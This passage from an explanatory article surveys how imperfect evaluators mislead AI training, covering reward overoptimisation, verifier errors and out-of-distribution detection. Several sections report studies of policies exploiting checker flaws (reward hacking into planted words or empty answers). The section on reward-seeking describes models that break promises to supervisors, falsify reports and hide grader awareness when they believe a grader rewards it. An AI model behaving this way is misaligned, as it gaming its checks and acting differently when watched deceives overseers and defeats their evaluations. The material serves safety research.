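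Ordinary random error in the scores cannot explain the fall in quality. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. With equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above the mean has an expected quality 2 points above the mean. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must be larger or more frequent among the highest-scoring outputs, as in the one-in-a-thousand example.

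Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as reinforcement learning. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) brings the amount of training data into the formula. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, performance grows roughly as

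√min(log M, K),

up to constant factors. Once K passes the level that log M sets, more optimisation brings no further gain. Doubling the useful budget means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, for both best-of-n and tilting.

### When a limit on divergence does not help

Limiting the divergence is supposed to keep the policy near outputs on which the evaluator is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. The policy's average score can then be arbitrarily high while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

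Suppose the chance that the evaluator overrates an output by more than t is 1/t². A policy could leave 99.999% of its outputs as they were and draw the remaining one in 100,000 from outputs overrated by more than a million. The average score would rise by at least 10 (a million divided by 100,000). The divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.00015 nats, and users would notice almost no difference in quality. If the chance were exp(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats, because outputs overrated by a million would be almost impossibly rare under the original policy.

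Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. However, they say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two of them and searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The scores of text from a language model looked light-tailed. The best sequence the search found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, for a negligible rise in the average score. Future reward models could have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

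An evaluator that only accepts or rejects has no tail, since its score is 0 or 1, but it can still do great damage with a very low error rate. The usual measure of this damage is regret, the gap between the best quality a policy could have reached and the quality it did reach. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a policy trained on the score with no penalty learns to produce only worthless outputs. Its regret is the largest possible, although the evaluator misjudged only 0.1% of the original outputs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the general point to earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, in which a few wrongly scored states were enough to cause nearly the worst possible regret.

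A divergence limit removes this danger only if it is strict relative to the error rate. Moving a policy entirely onto outputs that originally had probability ε takes log(1/ε) nats of divergence, which is 6.9 when ε is 0.1%. Moving half of its outputs there takes 2.8. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went to 10 nats, which is enough for a policy to move entirely onto outputs that originally had a probability of 0.005%.

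### Why trying again has a ceiling

A developer with an accept-or-reject evaluator can let the generator keep trying until an output passes. Suppose 20% of the generator's outputs are good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Each attempt has a 0.18 probability of producing a good output that passes and a 0.08 probability of producing a bad one that passes. Therefore, 69% of accepted outputs are good, by the base-rate formula in the previous section.

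That calculation doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The developer gets a correct, accepted answer 18% of the time with one attempt, 54% with five, and 69% with twenty. Further attempts don't raise the rate, because each one is another chance to accept a wrong answer as well as a correct one. If the false acceptance rate were zero, enough attempts would produce a correct answer every time.

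The ceiling also differs from problem to problem. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the other half. With a single attempt at each problem, 88% of accepted answers are correct, because few answers to the hard problems pass. If the developer keeps sampling until every problem has an accepted answer, accuracy among accepted answers falls to 54%, with 99% on the easy half and 8% on the hard half. The share of problems with a correct accepted answer rises from 41% to 54%, but the evaluator also accepts many more wrong answers.

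A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling on accuracy if it reduces false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Best-of-n with a large n works much like a very strict threshold, so its accuracy depends on the few outputs with the highest scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that this accuracy has a ceiling determined by how the evaluator performs when its false acceptance rate is near zero. Experiments with few samples cannot predict that ceiling because they contain hardly any outputs with scores that high.

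### Random errors and the factor J

Resampling leaves the generator unchanged, but training a policy on accept-or-reject verdicts changes its output with each step. The effect of the evaluator's errors then depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the output is good, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

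The effect of random errors follows from a short calculation. As before, let a and f be the shares of good and bad outputs that the checker accepts. Accepted outputs earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0. A good output then earns a on average and a bad one earns f. The difference is

J = a − f = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate,

the same quantity that shrinks the measured gap between two models in the previous section. If a share π of the policy's outputs is good, its average reward is f + Jπ. Training compares each output with this average. A good output is ahead by J(1 − π), and a bad one is behind by Jπ. With a perfect checker, these amounts would be 1 − π and π, so random errors multiply both by J.

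A checker that wrongly accepts 20% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones has a J of 0.7. Training on its rewards still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but each update is on average 70% as strong as it would be with an error-free checker. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information about which outputs are good, and below zero bad outputs get higher rewards on average than good ones.

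Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO, a common training method that also divides each comparison by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the share of good outputs on a prompt changes at the rate

η (J/σ) π²(1 − π)²,

where η is the learning rate. For any positive J, the share keeps growing towards 100%, and errors only affect how long that takes. A prompt that the policy never answers correctly stays at zero even with a perfect checker, because there is nothing to reinforce.

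The researchers tested the prediction by training the language model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipping the verdicts of the tests at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0 and 0.16% with J at −0.1. Training stopped too early to show whether all the runs with a positive J would have ended at the same level.

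With J at 0.3, the model did better when all the errors were false rejections (16.0%) than when all were false acceptances (14.6%). Rad and colleagues' formula accounts for the difference. On a prompt the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, false rejections slow learning to about 52% of its normal speed, and false acceptances slow it to about 23%. Most early outputs are bad, so accepting 70% of the bad ones at random makes the rewards vary much more, which slows learning because GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

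The prediction that errors only slow training also assumes there is no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of good and bad outputs, with more bad ones when J is lower. Extra training then cannot make up for the errors.

### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of them, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of the problems. This matches the formula, since reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 0.2 and reversing half gives J = 0.

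The result is weaker evidence about checkers than it first seems. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using stock phrases of mathematical reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 70.2% before declining, which suggests that much of the gain came from bringing out skills the model already had. Gupta and Joshi report a related study in which random rewards raised a similar model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi also report that in Lv and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, where J is still 0.4.

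In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) point out that most real checkers are fixed rules, which make the same mistake every time rather than erring at random, and that wrong answer keys are a common source of error. They studied keys made from a language model's own wrong answers. An earlier study had found that training on such keys lowered accuracy only slightly, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained the same model on wrong keys alone. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, depending on the benchmark. With 10% wrong keys, it was 1.5 points lower on average.

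When a question has a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one wrong answer, so J is below zero for that question even if the checker is reliable on others. The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the policy was likely to give the accepted wrong answers often. Five improved training methods did no better than plain GRPO when half the keys were wrong. One of them corrects for known error rates, but its correction assumes that errors are independent of the question.

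The same problem occurs with answer keys that people write. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a data set for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

An exploitable error in the checker is worse than a wrong answer key because one habit can earn the reward on every prompt, whereas a wrong key rewards a different mistake on each question. Egashira and colleagues isolated this effect with sums and differences of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write. They added one kind of error to the checker at a time and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly after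 training, on a single attempt.

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain word (A) | 64.3% | 54.3% |
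| Accepts anything with a certain word (B) | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly, so training with word B destroyed nearly all of their ability, even though at first few outputs contained the word and the checker's false acceptance rate was very low.

An output with the word always gets a reward of 1, while an output without it gets 1 only if the answer is right, which is about one time in five at the start. Training therefore favours the word from the first steps. As the word spreads, the false acceptance rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Once every output contains the word, all outputs get the same reward, so the policy has nothing more to learn from. This cannot happen with random errors, because the policy's behaviour does not affect their rates.

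The two words differ in the style of writing in which they normally occur, and the models adopted that style instead of just inserting the word into their usual answers. Word A came with ordinary, mostly correct working, while word B came with a style in which the models made up a result instead of calculating it. Training on word B therefore rewarded the models for giving up arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing a pattern are, according to the correct checker. They repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one mostly disappeared during training and did no harm. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and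 −0.14, but appeared in 12.8% and 5.9% of initial outputs. Accuracy ended at 2% with the more common phrase and 89% with the rarer one. Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of a pattern's frequency and its conditional advantage, but Egashira and colleagues report no such formula.

The initial error rate was also a poor guide in other cases. When the checker accepted wrong answers only on one side of the right answer, the range of accepted mistakes was half as wide as before. Yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed the model consistently too high or too low. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so its false rejection rate started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can avoid systematic false rejections by changing its behaviour, so they usually only delay learning.

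Whether a policy finds an exploitable error depends on what it already tends to output. An instruction-tuned model that never produced word B during training learned arithmetic normally, despite the flaw in the checker. When word B worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as fast as with a correct checker. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

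These were planted errors in a simple task, but policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a language-model judge accepted a meaningless opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist of only that opening. In another case, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Occasionally using a correct checker can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a correct one at every tenth step, the runs that had reached a plateau came close to normal accuracy. For word B, preventing collapse required a correct checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the planted word alongside correct working. The flawed checker still accepted everything they wrote, so they learned arithmetic only from the steps that used the correct one.

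## Why the failures that remain can be harder to detect

As a policy improves, a fixed evaluator can miss a growing share of the policy's failures, even if nobody uses the evaluator's scores to select outputs or train the policy. Training removes some kinds of failure faster than others, and if the evaluator rarely detects the kinds that remain, its false acceptance rate rises.

For any evaluator and policy,

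accepted failures per attempt = failure rate × false acceptance rate.

Suppose a policy fails obviously in 18% of attempts and subtly in 2%, and a judge accepts 5% of the obvious failures and 80% of the subtle ones. The judge then accepts failures in 0.9% + 1.6% = 2.5% of attempts, so its false acceptance rate, the share of failures it accepts, is 2.5/20, or 12.5%. If training cuts each kind of failure to 1% of attempts, accepted failures fall to 0.05% + 0.8% = 0.85% of attempts, but the false acceptance rate rises to 0.85/2, or 42.5%.

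The false acceptance rate rises whenever training removes a larger share of the failures the judge catches than of those it misses. Accepted failures per attempt still fall as long as the failure rate drops by a larger factor than the false acceptance rate rises.

### A cube in a tray

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot arm that has to put a 4 cm cube into a tray. A script controls the arm, with settings such as the height where it stops and whether it lets go of the cube. In each round, the arm made 100 attempts with random settings. The researchers kept the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes and fitted the next round's distribution of settings to them.

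The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that takes images as well as text. It received one picture of the final scene, taken by a low camera in front of the tray, and judged whether the robot had followed the instruction. The researchers recorded its verdicts but did not use them in training.

The experiment focused mainly on one kind of failure, the hover, in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor at the end. It was repeated with 20 random seeds and included two comparisons, one that never changed the settings and one that refitted them to all attempts, good or bad. The table covers the five rounds after the first, with 10,000 attempts per column.

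| | Never refitted | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training on successes made hovers about nine times rarer, while the judge became 1.6 times as likely to accept a hover when one occurred. Undetected hovers therefore became much rarer overall, but the judge accepted half of the hovers that remained, up from less than a third. This increase of 18.9 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval (9.7 to 28.1) because only 175 hovers remained.

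The cause is the shape of the tray, whose rim is 2 cm above its floor. When the arm holds the cube above the rim, the camera shows the gap underneath, but below the rim the front wall can hide the gap. Without refitting, the judge accepted 431 of 499 hovers below the rim and 66 of 1,093 at or above it. After training on successes, it accepted 82 of 91 below the rim and 4 of 84 at or above it. Its error rate in each group had barely changed, but a larger share of the hovers were below the rim. At the earlier rates, the judge would have accepted 47.8% of the new mix of hovers. It accepted 49.1% with all hovers pooled (the 50.0% in the table is an average over seeds).

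Guan and colleagues confirmed that the rim mattered in a separate test, which used hovers above and below it in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted 0 of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Acceptance of the hovers below the rim also depended on the camera angle. The judge accepted none in pictures taken from directly above, 16 from the side and all 160 from an oblique angle.

The researchers' original test set had not revealed the problem. All its hovers for this tray and camera were above the rim, and the judge accepted none of them. By the rules the researchers had fixed in advance, this combination of judge, task and camera had no blind spot.

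### What the refitting control leaves open

More than half of the increase, 10.3 of the 18.9 points, also appeared when the researchers refitted the settings to all attempts, so that portion does not depend on selecting successes. Part of the reason is that the initial heights were spread evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the fitted distribution was log-normal, which favours low values. Guan and colleagues calculate that this change alone would raise the share of commanded heights below 2 cm from 34.8% to 41.5%.

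Selecting successes added the other 8.6 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 15.8. This is probably because the script uses the same heights whether or not it then releases the cube, so training that lowers successful placements also lowers hovers, even though the selected data contain none. Hovers never disappear because the researchers capped the probability of release at 98%. The data do not establish whether selecting successes moved more hovers below the rim than refitting alone did, since the estimated difference is 6.9 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 14.6.

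Guan and colleagues have not yet run versions without the cap or with separate heights for holding and releasing. They say a neural network policy might not link the two in this way, and that they have established the main result for only one judge, task and camera. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is.

Developers may overlook this problem because hovers are rarer after training. They need about 100 hovers to estimate the share accepted to within 10 percentage points. The arm produces that many in about 600 attempts before training, but needs more than 5,000 afterwards. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting the failure rate together with accepted failures per attempt, the share of failures accepted, and the counts behind all three.

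### Stronger language models make errors that verifiers miss

Similar evidence exists for language models, although it comes from comparing different models instead of following one through training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each verifier saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

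Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of generator strength with that of problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 tries, and drew one wrong solution per generator for each problem. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weaker generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subject areas. The difficulty of a problem had no clear effect on how many errors they caught. But they wrongly rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, possibly because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers.

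Zhou and colleagues examined individual solutions to see why strong generators' errors are hard to catch. When a strong generator overlooked a case early on, the rest of its argument was often consistent with the mistake, while weak generators tended to contradict themselves. These examples suggest that errors are harder to catch when the rest of the argument is consistent with them, but they do not test this explanation.

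Wrong answer keys could also exaggerate the effect, because a strong generator probably writes more of the correct solutions that such keys mark wrong. The verifier and the stronger generator in the example come from the same developer, and models sometimes favour answers like their own, but this preference can't explain a trend that holds for nearly all the verifiers.

A verifier with these error rates is a poor filter for the stronger generator. If half of each generator's solutions were correct, at most 76% of the accepted solutions from Llama would be correct, and at most 55% of those from Qwen3. If the same error rates held on all problems, switching from Llama to Qwen3 would have to cut the share of generated solutions that are wrong by a factor of more than 2.6 to reduce accepted errors per attempt.

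Filtering can narrow the accuracy gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. Using a stronger verifier doesn't solve the problem of detecting strong generators' errors. GPT-4o was usually a better filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the generators got stronger. With solutions from Qwen2.5-72B, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

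Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs like these. Such tests may understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured this directly.

### Critics that reason before they score

The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study all wrote out their reasoning, but false acceptances still rose. Reasoning may be more useful when the problems change. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bringing Value Models Back* with critics, learned evaluators that read a partial solution and estimate the chance that the policy will go on to reach a correct answer. A discriminative critic outputs this estimate directly as a single number, while a generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

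The researchers trained both kinds of critic on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection to predict the success of the model Qwen3-8B-Base. They then tested them on problems that differed more and more from the training data. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions.

| Test problems | Shift from training data | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
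| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. Both critics had smaller errors on AIME24 and GPQA than on familiar problems, but this doesn't mean the shift helped them. If a policy nearly always fails on a set of problems, its chance of success is close to zero on most of them, so it is easy to predict.

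Shan and colleagues argue that a discriminative critic does too little computation for the task, since it runs the same number of steps however hard the problem is. In line with this, discriminative critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors, while generative critics improved with size. The comparison isn't completely even, because the generative critic's prompt also states the policy's size and average success rate. Without that information, the generative critic's error rose from 0.051 to 0.058 in a test without distribution shift. Training a policy with a generative critic also took about 2.1 times as much computation per step as the standard method.

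Other experiments favour discriminative models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative ones remained robust. Those verifiers judged whether an answer was correct, whereas Shan and colleagues' critics predicted a policy's success. The inputs also differed, since a new science question is unfamiliar but not designed to deceive. The better type of model may therefore depend on which kind of unfamiliar input a developer expects.

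### Systems that respond to signs of grading

Even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, test results can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it detects signs of grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, studies a tendency of this kind. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

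Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If the copies follow the grader, each writes more code in the style it believes the grader rewards, and the size of the difference between them measures reward-seeking. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might disbelieve them or recognise the test.

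Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law increased over the run. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The model's preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

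They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. With the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise in 87% of attempts and the second in 9%. With the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

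Suppose a model behaves like the late copies, and a developer tests it only where it believes the grader rewards honesty. The developer will find that it breaks 9% of its promises. But suppose only 20% of tasks in actual use give it that belief, and the rest suggest that completing the task is what counts, in which case it breaks 87%. Overall, it will break 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 87%, or about 71%. More tests of the same kind would measure the 9% more precisely but would not reveal the 87%.

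Højmark and colleagues conclude that a high score on an alignment test may not show whether a model will behave well without a grader. Retraining the model whenever it misbehaves in a test may not help, because the model may only learn more about what graders reward. Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. The researchers cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

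The method passed some checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Another group had trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests, and the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for that model, compared with 33 for the original.

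It is less clear how widely the o3 result applies. It comes from a single training run, mostly short tasks, and checkpoints without safety training. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with the open model Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, so a developer would need to test each model for it.

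Another option is to observe models outside tests. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing models during training, in evaluations and in the company's internal use.

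## Whether an evaluator can tell that an input is unfamiliar

A learned evaluator would do less harm on unfamiliar inputs if it abstained and left the judgment to a person. The obvious way to do this is to train a second model, a probability evaluator, on the same inputs as the first, and have the first abstain whenever the second returns a low probability. Christopher Bishop proposed a version of this for neural networks in 1994. For continuous data such as images, the second model returns a probability density, which researchers usually call the likelihood of the input.

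### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood, divided by the 3,072 numbers that make up the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

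New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the likelihood of a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A developer who rejected inputs with low likelihoods would therefore reject CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of image model. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so the failure is not symmetric.

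Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to pixel statistics. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that such images get a higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters are. In line with this, fading images towards grey raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

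### Why the densest region contains almost no samples

A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. The coordinates are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of the density at a point x is a constant minus half the squared distance from x to the centre, so the density is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 units from the centre. Samples almost never fall near the centre, despite the high density there, because that region has so little volume.

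Suppose a foreign distribution has the same centre and half the standard deviation. Its samples have an average squared distance of 768 from the centre, so their average log-likelihood under the original distribution is (3,072 − 768)/2, or 1,152 nats, higher than that of the original distribution's own samples. Yet they lie about 28 units from the centre, where the original distribution almost never produces samples.

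Information theorists call the shell a typical set, meaning the inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the distribution's average. This suggests abstaining on inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to batches of inputs. The test compares a batch's average log-likelihood with the training average and flags the batch if the gap is larger than in 99% of batches of familiar data.

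With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. But with Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, it flagged only 2% of CIFAR-10 pairs and 74% of batches of 25. A model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost exactly the same likelihoods as new faces, so no test based on average likelihood could have separated them. The test is also of limited use to an evaluator that must judge one output at a time.

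### A perfect density does not settle the matter

These failures might seem to come from imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they would persist if the model returned the exact density, because density depends on how the developer chooses to write the input down. If z = f(x) is another way to record the same input, and no information is lost, the densities are related by

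density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|,

where f′ is the slope of f. (With several dimensions, a determinant replaces the slope.) Stretching a region lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density.

Suppose an input is a number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density at x = 0.9 is nine times the density at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the unusual input. If the developer records x² or x⁴ instead, the densities change even though the inputs and their frequencies stay the same. With x², every input has the same density. With x⁴, the density for x = 0.1 is 81 times the density for x = 0.9, so 0.9 now looks like the unusual input.

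Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of inputs, some reversible recoding produces densities in that order. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A typicality test on single inputs also uses the density, so it fails for the same reason. The formula does not apply directly to discrete data such as text, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that similar arbitrary choices remain, such as how to split words into tokens.

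A ratio of two densities, such as q(x)/p(x) from the discussion of reweighting, avoids the problem because recoding divides both densities by the same factor. But the ratio requires a second distribution, so the developer must either guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like or collect some.

### What recent work has added

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a better density model can be a worse detector. In its simplest example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the exact density of the familiar inputs, a random foreign input has a lower density than a random familiar one 86% of the time. Under a model wrongly centred far to the left of 0, the figure rises to 92%, because that model assigns lower density to larger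 numbers and the foreign inputs tend to be larger. If the foreign inputs had been centred on −2, the same model would usually have rated them as more likely than the familiar ones.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted bell curves to the internal features of an image classifier, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. A modern diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also failed to detect unfamiliar images.

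Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: typical sets, errors in the estimated density, and likelihoods that mostly reflect low-level features shared by many kinds of image. It tries to detect unfamiliar inputs from the random noise from which a model generates images, instead of from the images themselves. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that most fixes still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods computed at every node of the model, but it too works on batches. The problem may be less common outside images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it seldom appears in tabular data.

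### An evaluator's own uncertainty

Instead of estimating the density of inputs, a developer can have the evaluator abstain when its uncertainty is high. But this uncertainty is about which verdict to give, and it can be low even when the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that confidently labels an aeroplane as one or the other.

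In tests of 14 image classifiers, thresholds that kept 95% of familiar images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, more than 92% of examples from two unfamiliar data sets passed, compared with the 95% that would have passed if the model had abstained at random on 5% of inputs.

Training a classifier on foreign examples helps it detect unfamiliar inputs if those inputs resemble the examples. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave a classifier an extra class for "anything else" and filled it with cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to one of its ordinary classes, porcupines. Teaching a classifier to be unsure about foreign images also lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on altered familiar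 images, which it should still have recognised.

### Disagreement among several evaluators

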